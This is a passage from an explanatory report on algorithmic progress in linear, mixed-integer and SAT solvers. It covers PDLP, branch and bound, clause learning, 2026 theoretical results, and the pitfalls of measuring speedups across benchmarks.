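The figure for the largest models probably rests on few examples. The list of 82 models, from a test collection of almost the same size, includes only 11 with more than 500,000 constraints. It is also unclear how much of the difference came from size itself. Larger models usually take longer, and an improvement can help more on a model that takes hours than on one that takes a fraction of a second. Sorting the models by the old solver's running time as well as by size would help separate the effects of size and running time.

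Progress was also uneven over time. The burst that Bixby measured came after the mid-1980s, when many practitioners thought that linear programming software was about as good as it could get. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) reports "little progress" since 2004. By 2022 Bixby had revised this slightly, finding no significant algorithmic improvement from 2004 until about 2015, after which simplex methods became about three times faster on "large" models.

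Computers and models kept growing during the pause, so larger problems did not automatically bring better algorithms. Demand for faster algorithms also continued. Bixby pointed to electricity auctions and other applications where linear programming was still too slow, although practitioners commonly called it a solved problem. One airline scheduling model with about 157,000 constraints took 18 hours to solve. The 2022 study found a ninefold average gain in linear programming between 2001 and 2020, which is compatible with Bixby's account if most of the gain came before 2004 or after 2015.

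### A method for very large models

Some newer work gives up precision to reach sizes that simplex and barrier methods can't handle. Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *PDLP*, describe a solver that never has to solve a system of equations. It keeps a plan and a set of prices, and repeatedly adjusts each in response to the other. For the workshop, a simplified version of the two adjustments is:

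new amounts = old amounts + step × (profit per unit − cost of machine time per unit at current prices)

new prices = old prices + step × (hours used − hours available)

After each adjustment, the solver replaces any negative amount or price with zero. If the plan overuses machine C, the price of machine C rises, and the next plan uses less of it. The actual method calculates the hours from an extrapolated plan, which helps the plans and prices converge.

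Almost all the work is multiplying the table of coefficients by a list of numbers. This creates no new nonzeros, so the memory needed stays roughly proportional to the model's size. But such methods can take a very large number of steps to reach an accurate answer. PDLP reduces the number of steps by rescaling the model, adapting the step size and periodically restarting from an average of recent points. On NETLIB, a standard collection of test models, these and other changes made the basic method 75 times faster at finding accurate solutions.

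Applegate and colleagues then assembled eleven models with between 125 million and 6.3 billion nonzeros, and gave each solver six days per model. They compared PDLP with Gurobi's barrier and simplex solvers on machines with up to one terabyte of memory. The table shows seven of the eleven:

| Model | Nonzeros | PDLP | Barrier | Faster of the two simplex methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic assignment (wil100) | 198 million | 0.3 hours | out of memory | over 144 hours |
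| Tour of 10 million stars | 476 million | 3.0 hours | 28.1 hours | 40.2 hours |
| Statistical matching | 2.8 billion | 9.3 hours | out of memory | 32.4 hours |
| Tour of 100 million stars | 6.3 billion | 21.1 hours | out of memory | out of memory |
| Retail supply chain | 403 million | 18.9 hours | 2.5 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Production and inventory | 500 million | over 144 hours | 5.8 hours | 43.7 hours |
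| Heat sources, hard version | 125 million | over 144 hours | out of memory | unsolved |

PDLP solved eight of the eleven models, and Gurobi's three methods together solved four. The model in the first row shows how much memory a barrier method can need. Storing the values and positions of its 198 million nonzeros takes about 2.4 gigabytes, but the barrier solver ran out of memory with a thousand gigabytes available.

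Gurobi was much faster than PDLP on most smaller models, so the gain from switching to PDLP depends strongly on size. Size isn't the only factor, though. PDLP failed on the hard heat-source model, but in 60 hours it solved an easier one with exactly the same numbers of variables, constraints and nonzeros.

The solvers also didn't produce equally good answers. PDLP satisfied the limits very closely, but could stop once it had shown that its objective value was within about 1% of the best possible. Gurobi's target gap is far smaller, so the ratio of their times isn't strictly a speedup. Applegate and colleagues argue that looser targets would have made little difference to Gurobi, because its barrier method mostly failed for lack of memory, and its simplex methods only have a plan and prices that both satisfy their limits once they reach the optimum. PDLP's final gaps were also less than 0.4%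 on every model it solved.

Loosening the constraints would be more dangerous. On a model of the Irish electricity grid, SCS, another approximate solver, finished in 40 seconds, but its objective value was more than 13% away from the true one because its plan slightly violated the constraints. When the researchers required greater accuracy, it failed to finish within an hour. PDLP addresses this with "feasibility polishing". Once the plan is nearly optimal, the solver temporarily ignores the objective and looks for a nearby plan that satisfies the constraints. Without polishing, PDLP solved only two of the eleven models.

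Applegate and colleagues estimate that their experiments at this scale would have cost about $20,000 on a commercial cloud service. They generated many of the models themselves because few of that size were publicly available. The core ideas, however, came from work on smaller problems. Researchers in computer vision had popularized the basic method, and the 2021 version of PDLP, which already had most of the improvements, was tested on models with at most 90 million nonzeros.

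### Graphics processors

Graphics processors perform thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits PDLP's multiplications. Even on an ordinary processor, using 32 threads made PDLP almost eight times faster on the statistical matching model. On small models, extra threads can slow PDLP down.

Applegate and colleagues report that cuPDLP, a version of PDLP for graphics processors, has performed comparably to commercial solvers. Developers have added variants of PDLP or cuPDLP to several solvers, including COPT, FICO Xpress, HiGHS and NVIDIA's cuOpt. The researchers didn't time any of these in their own tests, but they expect a graphics processor to beat their program on any model that fits in its memory. Some of the eleven models are too large for a single graphics processor. In the 100-million-star model, the nonzeros alone take up about 76 gigabytes.

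Gains of this kind are hard to divide between hardware and algorithms. Bixby gave a proper breakdown for one case from the 1990s, in which a new CPLEX barrier solver was about 40 times faster than IBM's. He attributed a factor of three to four to newer hardware, four to five to running on eight processors, and the remaining three to four to a better order for eliminating unknowns. With PDLP, such a breakdown would depend on whether the change in hardware or in algorithm is counted first, because moving from simplex to PDLP may slow solving on an ordinary processor but speed it up on a graphics processor.

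### The theoretical results of November 2026

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to two of the main theoretical problems in linear programming. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes both as major progress.

One is a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning that the bound on its number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but his bound also depended on the length of the numbers in the model. It would rise if the workshop's machine A had 8.0000001 hours available instead of 8. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the new algorithm uses no randomness and answers the ninth problem on the mathematician Stephen Smale's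 list of great open problems.

A strongly polynomial algorithm will not necessarily make solvers faster. Practical solvers mostly work with numbers of a fixed length, about 16 digits, so they gain little from a guarantee that covers numbers of any length. The guarantee also does not limit the size of the constant factors in the running time. Khachiyan's method was a theoretical breakthrough, but practitioners quickly abandoned it and kept using the simplex method, which had no polynomial-time guarantee.

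The other result concerns how many steps the simplex method needs. In 1957, Warren Hirsch conjectured that a walk between any two corners never needs more steps than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. The workshop's solid has six faces in three dimensions, so the limit is three steps, which is how many the primal simplex method took. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) explains that the conjecture would have accounted for the small number of steps the simplex method usually takes. Francisco Santos disproved it in 2010 with a shape that exceeds the limit by about 5%. That left the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which requires only that some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions limit the number of steps needed.

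OpenAI's proof shows that this is false too. For some families of shapes, the shortest walk between two corners grows faster than any polynomial. A simplex method that only moves from corner to neighboring corner therefore can't guarantee a polynomial number of steps, whatever rule it uses to choose edges.

Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, expects the result to have little practical effect. The smallest counterexample from the construction has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, a figure Huiberts got from an AI model. Real simplex programs also don't follow the theoretical procedure exactly. They often perturb the model, changing its limits or costs by tiny amounts, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with perturbed limits can run in polynomial time. Combined with the new result, this means perturbation provably speeds up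 the simplex method in the worst case. The solver CPLEX had already been perturbing its models for more than twenty years to stop the dual simplex method from cycling.

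## Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. An airline can't put 2.4 aircraft on a route, and a decision such as whether to open a warehouse becomes a variable that must be 0 or 1. This requirement makes the problem much harder, but it has left developers more room for improvement. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made solvers roughly 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs and 9 times faster on linear programs.

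The gains were largest on the instances that had taken old solvers longest. Part of this pattern comes from how researchers choose and time their instances, and size is a poor guide to difficulty in this field, so the pattern does not show that progress depends on problem size.

### Branch and bound

Suppose a delivery firm has $300,000 to spend and parking for five vehicles. A truck carries 8 tonnes and costs $70,000, and a van carries 5 tonnes and costs $40,000. If x is the number of trucks and y the number of vans, the problem, with money in units of $10,000, is:

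- Maximize the load: 8x + 5y
- Budget: 7x + 4y ≤ 30
- Parking: x + y ≤ 5
- Both numbers must be whole and not negative.

A branch-and-bound solver first drops the whole-number requirement. That leaves a linear program, called the relaxation, whose best plan is 3⅓ trucks and 1⅔ vans, carrying 35 tonnes. No whole-number plan can carry more, because the relaxation also allows every whole-number plan. The solver then splits the problem into two cases, one with at most three trucks and one with at least four. This removes the fractional plan without losing any whole-number plan.

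The solver treats each case in the same way. It stops splitting a case when the relaxation has a whole-number answer, has no answer, or can't beat the best plan so far. Each relaxation is a node of the search tree, which here has seven nodes:

| Node | Extra limits | Best plan of the relaxation | Tonnes | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3.33 trucks, 1.67 vans | 35 | splits on trucks |
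| 2 | at most 3 trucks | 3 trucks, 2 vans | 34 | records the plan |
| 3 | at least 4 trucks | 4 trucks, 0.5 vans | 34.5 | splits on vans |
| 4 | at least 4 trucks, no vans | 4.29 trucks | 34.3 | splits on trucks |
| 5 | at least 4 trucks, at least 1 van | none within budget | – | stops |
| 6 | exactly 4 trucks, no vans | 4 trucks | 32 | stops, since 34 is better |
| 7 | at least 5 trucks, no vans | none within budget | – | stops |

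The search finds the best plan at node 2 and uses nodes 3 to 7 only to prove that no other plan is better. *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2010), a guide to a public library of test instances, describes this as typical: finding the best plan is often much easier than proving it is the best.

A slightly improved solver would need only three nodes. Every whole-number plan carries a whole number of tonnes, so the limit of 34.5 at node 3 can be rounded down to 34, which node 2 has already reached.

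### Cutting planes and presolve

A cutting plane is an extra constraint that every whole-number plan satisfies but the relaxation's best plan breaks. In the delivery example, multiplying the budget limit by 2/7 gives 2x + (8/7)y ≤ 60/7. Lowering 8/7 to 1 cannot increase the left side, so 2x + y is at most 60/7, or about 8.57. For whole numbers of vehicles, 2x + y is also whole, so it is at most 8. The fractional plan breaks this limit, with 2x + y = 8.33. With the new constraint, the relaxation's best plan is three trucks and two vans, and the solver finishes at the first node.

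Presolve simplifies and tightens an instance before the search begins. Achterberg, Bixby and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Row Presolve Reductions in Mixed Integer Programming*, give an example with three yes-or-no decisions, any two of which exclude each other:

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 become x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1

Both versions allow the same whole-number plans. But under the three separate constraints, every variable in the relaxation can equal ½, for a total of 1.5. The merged constraint limits the total to 1.

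Removing constraints can also make a problem harder to solve, because a constraint that excludes no whole-number plan may still tighten the relaxation, as every cutting plane does. Achterberg and colleagues cite earlier tests in which presolve and cutting planes were by far the most important tools of modern solvers.

### Why hard instances can gain more

Suppose someone has n boxes weighing 2 kg each and wants to pick some that weigh exactly n kg in total, where n is odd. This is impossible, because the total is always even. But a relaxation can use half a box, so branch and bound can't rule out a case until it has accepted more than half of the boxes or rejected more than half. Robert Jeroslow published an example of this kind in 1974. A solver that first divides the equation by two can stop at the first node, because the solution would require n/2 boxes, which isn't a whole number.

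| Boxes | Nodes with branch and bound alone | Nodes after dividing by two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 1 |
| 11 | 1,847 | 1 |
| 21 | 1.4 million | 1 |
| 31 | 1.2 billion | 1 |

The same simple step reduces the tree 11-fold in the first row and 1.2-billion-fold in the last. The gain depends on how large the tree was, which isn't the same as the size of the instance. With 30 boxes, for example, any 15 of them are a solution, and branch and bound finds one at the first node.

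Real instances behave similarly. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, a 2022 study by Thorsten Koch, Timo Berthold, Jaap Pedersen and Charlie Vanaret, gives timings for old solvers on an 870 MHz Pentium III and new ones on a modern computer. The speedups below therefore include a roughly 20-fold gain from hardware.

| Instance | Nodes, old | Nodes, new | Time, old | Time, new | Speedup with hardware |
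|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neos-1122047 | 64 | 1 | 79 seconds | 1.28 seconds | 62 |
| cap6000 | 16,768 | 1 | 268 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 2,680 |
| neos1171737 | 28,354 | 1 | 32 hours | 2.67 seconds | 43,725 |
| mas76 | 467,454 | 192,719 | 198 seconds | 3.50 seconds | 57 |
| air05 | 1,961 | 2,189 | 440 seconds | 2.11 seconds | 209 |

The first three instances now need only one node. Excluding the hardware gain, the speedup is about 3 for the instance that used to need 64 nodes and about 2,200 for the one that needed 28,354. But a large tree doesn't guarantee a large gain. The biggest tree in the table, for mas76, shrank by only slightly more than half.

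### Old and new solvers on one machine

To separate algorithms from hardware, the four researchers also ran both generations of solvers on the same eight-core computer. For each instance, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. The old solvers were versions of CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK from 2000 to 2003. The new solvers were versions of CPLEX, Xpress, MOSEK, Gurobi and COPT from 2017 to 2020. MOSEK and COPT were used only in the linear programming tests.

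Taking the best of each group matters because solvers with the same average speed can differ 1,000-fold on a single instance. However, as with Bixby's estimate for linear programming, a user would not know in advance which solver to pick.

The researchers estimated the hardware gain by running unchanged programs on the Pentium III and the new computer. A barrier solver sped up 21-fold on average across 33 linear programs, ranging from 16-fold to 47-fold. A program for network flows sped up 20-fold, but only half as much when the computer's other cores were busy.

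| | Linear programs | Mixed-integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Instances tested | 60 | 339 |
| Solved by both generations within 24 hours | 56 | 105 |
| Average speedup from algorithms | 9 | 50 |
| Equivalent yearly improvement | 12% | 22% |
| Average speedup with hardware | 180 | 1,000 |

The averages are shifted geometric means over the instances that both generations solved. The new solvers could use eight threads, while the old mixed-integer solvers used one, so the factor of 50 includes some benefit from extra cores.

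In linear programming, individual algorithms often did not get faster. The ninefold gain compares the best choice available in 2020 with the best available in 2001. With enough time and memory, the old solvers could handle almost every linear program that the new ones could. The exceptions were mostly very large. No solver could solve one instance with 29 million variables when researchers released it in 2008. CPLEX solved it in 2009 after 139 days, and newer solvers later took 16.5 hours on an 88-core machine.

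For mixed-integer programs, the average speedup leaves out most of the progress. No old solver could solve 149 of the 240 instances in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, even with a full day on the modern computer. (The paper gives 156 in one place, but its figure of 62% matches 149.) The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on these 149 instances, and all three new mixed-integer solvers could solve 105 of them.

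### Earlier and later comparisons

Several comparisons report separate speedups for harder instances. The 2022 study summarizes two tests of CPLEX, and announcements for Gurobi 11.0, Gurobi's *Global MINLP Optimality, Plus More Performance Improvements*, for version 12.0, and a release note for Gurobi 13.0 give newer figures:

| Comparison | All instances | Harder instances | Definition of "harder" |
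|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX, 1997 to 2002 | 12 | 528 | over 27 hours with the old version |
| CPLEX, 2002 to 2012 | 4.71 | up to 78.6 | difficult for the old version |
| Gurobi 10 to 11 | 1.09 | 1.12 | over 100 seconds |
| Gurobi 11 to 12 | 1.13 | 1.19 | over 100 seconds |
| Gurobi 12 to 13 | 1.08 | 1.16 | over 100 seconds |

Harder instances gain more in every row, but the difference has become much smaller. Over the three Gurobi releases combined, the speedup is 1.33 for all instances and 1.55 for the harder ones.

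The largest speedup figures come from multiplying many comparisons together. In 2007, Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on about 1,900 instances with a limit of 30,000 seconds. Bixby multiplied the average speedups from each version to the next and got a total of over 29,000-fold. Later versions of Gurobi added a factor of 43. By 2017, Bixby put the total speedup since 1991 at over 1.3 million-fold, or 1.8-fold a year.

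On these figures, 2017 software on a 1991 computer would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a 2017 computer. Bixby calculated this ratio, but Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested a similar comparison by experiment on logic problems. Mittelmann, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, puts the historic speedup in mixed-integer programming at a trillion. That figure is consistent with Bixby's total only if it also includes a hardware gain of nearly a millionfold.

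Andrea Lodi directly compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, apparently on the same set of tests, and found a geometric mean speedup of 67.9, far below the 29,000 figure.

Part of the gap probably arises because Bixby's method drops any instance that neither of two consecutive versions can solve. Suppose the time limit is 10,000 seconds. Instance A takes 1,000 seconds with the first version of a solver and 10 seconds with the second and third. Instance B reaches the limit with the first two versions and takes 100 seconds with the third. Only A counts in the first comparison, which gives a speedup of 100. In the second, A's speedup is 1 and B's is 100, so the geometric mean is 10. Multiplying the two results gives a total speedup of 1,000, although neither instance has a measured speedup above 100 from the first version to the third.

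The direct comparison would give 100. It has the opposite fault, because B might have taken years with the first version but is counted as taking 10,000 seconds. Both methods depend heavily on unfinished runs, since the 1991 version of CPLEX solved only 15% of Lodi's instances within the time limit and the 2007 version solved 67%.

The newest cumulative figure, for Gurobi alone, is an 84-fold speedup since version 1.1, reported in Gurobi's *Unmatched Performance* as of December 2026. This is lower than the 92-fold speedup Gurobi had reported for version 13.0, even though version 14.0 is 26% faster than 13.0 according to Gurobi's *What's New*. The total fell because the company had changed the test computer and the set of instances.

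Progress seems to have slowed. By Bixby's figures, each of Gurobi's first six major upgrades brought a speedup of 1.3-fold to 2.5-fold, compared with 8% to 26% for each of the latest four.

The biggest single gain in Bixby's test was a tenfold speedup in 1998, when CPLEX's developers systematically added ideas from some thirty years of published theory. Developers had left these ideas unused, even though researchers had shown in 1983 and 1987, by modifying commercial solvers, that some of the ideas could solve instances that had seemed intractable. The gain therefore didn't depend on a recent increase in computing power.

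### How to count unsolved instances

The four researchers left the 149 newly solvable instances out of their average because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed. They then showed what would happen if they had included them. The table gives the "speedup" on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark under different rules:

| An unsolved run counts as | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
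| the time limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The solvers are the same in every cell. If the old solvers fail on 70% of the instances, each tenfold increase in the penalty multiplies the geometric mean by 10^0.7, or about 5, regardless of how good the new solvers are. Gurobi's 84-fold figure uses the tenfold penalty and covers only instances in its over-100-second bracket, so it isn't comparable with the factor of 50.

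### Which instances enter the average

Some of the extra gain on hard instances comes from the lower limit on measured times. In the 2022 study, any time below one second counted as one second, so an instance that took an old solver 20 seconds could show a speedup of at most 20, while one that took a day could show up to 86,400.

Running time also depends on luck, since reordering the constraints of an instance can change it greatly. Suppose two equally good solvers each take either 10 or 1,000 seconds on each instance, at random. On the instances where the first solver takes 1,000 seconds, the second has a geometric mean of 100 seconds, so it looks ten times faster. The reverse is true on the instances where the second takes 1,000 seconds.

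The figure of 528 may have this problem because it covers instances on which the older version was slow, and some of them were probably slow by bad luck. Sorting instances by the slower of the two solvers' times would treat both solvers alike.

Researchers also discard the instances that remain too hard. The 2022 study excluded those that no new solver finished within six hours. Five instances from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB were still unsolved, despite substantial efforts. Gurobi discards 2,355 of the 9,391 instances in its current test set because no version can solve them. These instances are among the hardest, and they have no measurable gain. The rule that harder instances gain more therefore applies only to those that a newer solver has solved.

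Other choices understate progress. In the CPLEX comparison from 2002 to 2012, the old version reached the 10,000-second limit on 732 instances and the new one on 87, so the true gains were larger than measured. Planners also avoid building models that current solvers can't handle, which leaves libraries with few of the problems that only later solvers made practical.

Solver companies tune their products to the public benchmarks, so the four researchers say they may have overestimated progress. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023) shows how much settings can matter. By automatically choosing better settings for CPLEX, the adapter solved 232 of the 240 benchmark instances, more than any other solver in the comparison, and had the lowest geometric mean time.

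These biases make the exact ratio between hard and easy instances unreliable, but they don't explain the whole pattern. A one-second minimum can't account for a drop from 28,354 nodes to one, and bad luck is unlikely to explain why every old solver failed on 149 instances that the new ones mostly solve in minutes.

### Size and difficulty

Koch and colleagues wrote in 2010 that nobody can predict a solver's performance from an instance's dimensions alone. Some instances with 60 variables and 6 constraints were extremely hard for the best solvers of the time, while others with 100,000 variables took less than a minute.

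Bixby describes a customer's model with 44 constraints and 51 variables on which branch and bound made no progress after 1.4 days and 32 million nodes. The cause was integer variables with no upper or lower bounds. A small example of the same difficulty is to maximize x + y subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1, where x and y are unbounded integers. The relaxation has an optimal value of ½, and however often the solver branches on x or y, it can find another fractional solution farther from the origin. Presolve can divide the constraint by two and round down the right-hand side to get x + y ≤ 0, which solves the problem immediately.

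None of these comparisons of mixed-integer solvers sorted instances by size, and the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark also excludes instances with more than a million nonzero coefficients. The speedups by difficulty therefore provide little evidence about whether larger instances gain more.

Tests of old and new solvers on identical instances show algorithmic progress in mixed-integer programming at fixed problem size. Gurobi (2021) reports that the number of unsolved instances in its tests fell from 1,259 with version 1.1 to 122 with version 9.5, on the same machine and with the same time limit. Public records show a similar trend, although they include hardware gains. When the 2003 edition of MIPLIB appeared, 35 of its 60 instances had no known optimal solution. By the end of 2010, only four still lacked one. In 2024, MIPLIB updated the status of 30 instances from its 2017 edition, many of them to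 "easy", which means solvable within an hour on an ordinary computer.

Algorithmic progress on any one instance usually ends. The four researchers describe a common sequence in which a new algorithm first makes an instance solvable, then improvements in algorithms and hardware reduce its solving time until it becomes easy. After that, most further gains come from hardware.

### Why faster machines help little

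The four researchers expect more and faster processor cores to help little with the instances that solvers still can't handle. The old solvers solved only 14 more instances when given up to 24 hours instead of two, while new algorithms made 149 more solvable.

In the box example, going from 21 boxes to 31 makes the tree about 850 times larger. A computer 850 times faster could handle only ten more boxes in the same time, whereas dividing by two removes the need to search.

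Better algorithms also reduce the benefit of adding cores to some extent, because extra cores mainly help a solver process many nodes at once, and better algorithms leave fewer nodes to process. The number of instances that needed only one node rose from 2 to 25 of the 339. A single-threaded solver was fastest on four of the 13 newly solvable instances that still took more than half an hour.

The researchers also expect diminishing returns from algorithms, because each new idea helps a smaller share of instances. But supercomputers have solved only a few of the remaining hard instances, including ds and stp3d from the 2003 library. A run on 103,680 cores found better solutions to t1717, another instance from that library, but as of January 2021 nobody had proved any solution optimal.

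## Boolean satisfiability

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a set of conditions all hold. It resembles a mixed-integer program in which every variable is 0 or 1 and there is nothing to maximize. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) reports that SAT's first big successes were in automated planning and in testing and verifying computer hardware. Thousands of other uses followed.

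SAT solvers have kept improving on instances unchanged since 2002. The gains tend to be largest on the instances that took old solvers longest, but some of that pattern may come from chance variation in the timings.

### Backtracking search

An instance of SAT is a formula made up of clauses. Each clause lists some conditions, and at least one of them must hold. This formula has three clauses:

- a or b
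- (not a) or b
- (not b) or c

Setting b and c to true satisfies the formula, whatever the value of a. A fourth clause, (not b) or (not c), would make it unsatisfiable, because the first two clauses together force b to be true, and c would then have to be both true and false.

Three variables have only eight combinations of values, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰. The main method of the early 1990s, called DPLL after its inventors' initials, avoids trying them all one by one:

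1. Pick a variable and guess its value.
2. Set every other variable whose value the clauses now force.
3. If some clause can no longer hold, undo the latest guess and try the opposite value. If both values have failed, go back to the guess before it.
4. Continue until every clause holds or there are no guesses left to reverse.

In the four-clause formula, guessing that a is true forces b and then c to be true, which violates the fourth clause. Guessing that a is false leads to the same dead end, so the formula has no solution.

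### Clause learning

In 1996, João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah presented Grasp, a solver that finds which guesses caused each dead end and adds a clause that rules out that combination. It can also jump back over guesses that had nothing to do with the dead end.

Suppose a longer formula contains these four clauses:

- (not a) or y or z
- (not a) or y or (not z)
- (not a) or (not y) or z
- (not a) or (not y) or (not z)

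If a is true, no values of y and z satisfy all four clauses. Suppose the solver guesses that a is true, then guesses values for k unrelated variables before it tries y. Plain backtracking fails with both values of y, and it repeats both failures for all 2ᵏ combinations of the unrelated variables before it changes a. A clause-learning solver adds "(not a) or (not y)" after the first dead end and "not a" after the second, so it never sets a to true again.

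| Unrelated variables | Dead ends with backtracking | Dead ends with clause learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 2 |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 2 |
| 30 | 2.1 billion | 2 |

The gain depends on the length of the search, not the size of the formula. If the solver tried y immediately after a, both methods would hit only two dead ends, even with a thousand unrelated variables. On a short search, learning can slow the solver down, because it has to store the new clauses and keep checking them. Later solvers such as Glucose became faster partly by deleting learned clauses that seemed unhelpful.

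Marques-Silva's timings, which Grace reproduces, show a similar pattern. One instance took 13.57 seconds with Posit, a backtracking solver from 1994, and 0.22 seconds with Grasp, a 62-fold speedup. The time for another fell from 311 seconds to 0.02 seconds, a speedup of about 15,000-fold. However, Marques-Silva chose the instances to illustrate fast progress, and it is unclear whether both solvers ran on the same hardware.

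A fairer comparison uses two programs that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style, one with backtracking and one with clause learning. Fichte and colleagues ran both on 200 instances, after the same preprocessing. On a 2019 machine, backtracking solved 45 instances and clause learning solved 104. On a 1999 machine, they solved 4 and 31.

Clause learning doesn't remove the exponential worst case. SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for many other hard problems. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it. Some simple formulas are also hard for clause learning in particular. One family encodes the question of whether n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with no sharing. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the type of reasoning behind clause learning needs exponentially many steps to show that they can't.

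### Competition results from 2007 to 2011

Researchers have held regular SAT competitions since 2002. The organizers of the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions reused some industrial and handcrafted instances, which allowed Grace to compare the fastest time on the same instance in consecutive competitions. There were 189 such comparisons:

| Fastest time in the earlier competition | Comparisons | Average ratio of later to earlier time | Yearly reduction in time |
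|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 20 | 0.83 | 9% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 59 | 0.74 | 14% |
| Over 100 seconds | 110 | 0.58 | 24% |

If hard instances do improve faster, as Grace points out, progress on any particular instance should slow down as it becomes easier.

Part of the difference comes from the second period, when the hardware changed. The 2011 processors had a slower clock speed but much more memory. From 2007 to 2009, when the machines were identical, the yearly reductions were 8%, 12% and 16%. From 2009 to 2011 they were 21%, 21% and 43%, but the easiest group contained only two instances.

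Entrants could have tuned their solvers to instances they had seen before. Grace doubts this mattered much, because progress was faster on random formulas, and the organizers generate new ones for each competition.

For random formulas, Grace compared types of formula instead of individual instances. About half the formulas of each type are satisfiable and half are not, and the two halves take very different times to solve. The median time can therefore jump from one half to the other. Grace used the 25th percentile, the time within which the fastest quarter of formulas were solved, and the 75th. These are the average ratios of later to earlier time over two years:

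| Time in the earlier competition | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 1.57 | – |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Over 100 seconds | 0.12 | 0.57 |

At the 25th percentile, the trend is much steeper than for industrial and handcrafted instances. (Grace also gives a yearly reduction of 76% for the hardest group, but a ratio of 0.12 over two years is equivalent to 65% a year.) At the 75th percentile, the order is reversed, with formula types of medium difficulty improving by 47% a year and hard ones by 25%, although the medium group contains only four comparisons.

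### Regression to the mean

Running times depend partly on luck, as they do for mixed-integer programs. An instance that was slow in one competition therefore tends to be faster in the next, even if the solvers are no better. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose that better solvers cut the time for every instance by exactly 30% over two years, or 16% a year. All the instances are equally hard, but each takes either 100 or 150 seconds at random in the first competition, and either 70 or 105 seconds, again at random, in the second.

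| First time | Possible second times | Average ratio | Apparent yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 70 or 105 seconds | 0.88 | 6% |
| 150 seconds | 70 or 105 seconds | 0.58 | 24% |

Every instance improved equally, but the slower ones seem to improve four times as fast as the others. These rates are close to Grace's 9% and 24%.

Luck probably accounts for less of the trend in the real data than in the example, where it alone decides which group an instance belongs to. Grace's instances range over about six orders of magnitude in difficulty, so most of those in the slow group would have been there anyway. If 60% of a group had bad luck the first time and 40% had good luck, the average ratio in the example would be 0.70, compared with 0.73 for an even split. Luck would have to change running times by much more than it does in the example to create a gap as wide as the one between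 0.74 and 0.58. It can, since some searches take far longer than is typical for their instance, but Grace used the fastest of many solvers, which offsets some of the bad luck.

The random formulas give more reason for suspicion. Nearly all the types that first took less than a second became slower at the 25th percentile, by an average of 57% over two years. Solvers are unlikely to have become that much worse at easy formulas, but a new draw of formulas would tend to make types that had looked unusually easy look harder.

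The averages also leave out instances that solvers finished in only one of the two competitions. As with mixed-integer programming, this can hide the largest gains.

### Old solvers on a new machine

In their Time Leap Challenge, Fichte and colleagues compared progress in algorithms with progress in hardware by running new solvers on an old machine and old solvers on a new one. The old machine was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a 2019 server. Solvers had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 instances.

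| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| Any of the three old solvers | | 87 | 124 |
| Any of the three new solvers | | 124 | 198 |

The two teams performed about equally well. New solvers on the old machine solved 77 to 106 instances each, and old solvers on the new machine solved 71 to 93. Each team's solvers together solved 124 instances. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms were at least as important as better hardware.

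In the table, the best new solver solves 33 more instances than the best old one on the 1999 machine (106 to 73) and 102 more on the 2019 machine (195 to 93). A constant-factor gain could produce this widening gap, so the results don't establish that algorithmic gains grow with computing power.

Suppose a new solver is ten times faster than an old one on every instance, and a new machine is ten times faster than an old machine. On the old machine, the old solver would need the following times for 200 instances:

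- 50 instances: under 900 seconds
- 20 instances: 900 to 9,000 seconds
- 80 instances: 9,000 to 90,000 seconds
- 50 instances: over 90,000 seconds

With a 900-second limit, the old solver solves 50 instances on the old machine and the new solver solves 70. On the new machine, they solve 70 and 150. The new solver's lead grows from 20 instances to 80, although it is ten times as fast as the old solver on both machines. A count of solved instances shows which solver is better on a particular test, but calculating the speedup from it requires knowing how difficult the instances are.

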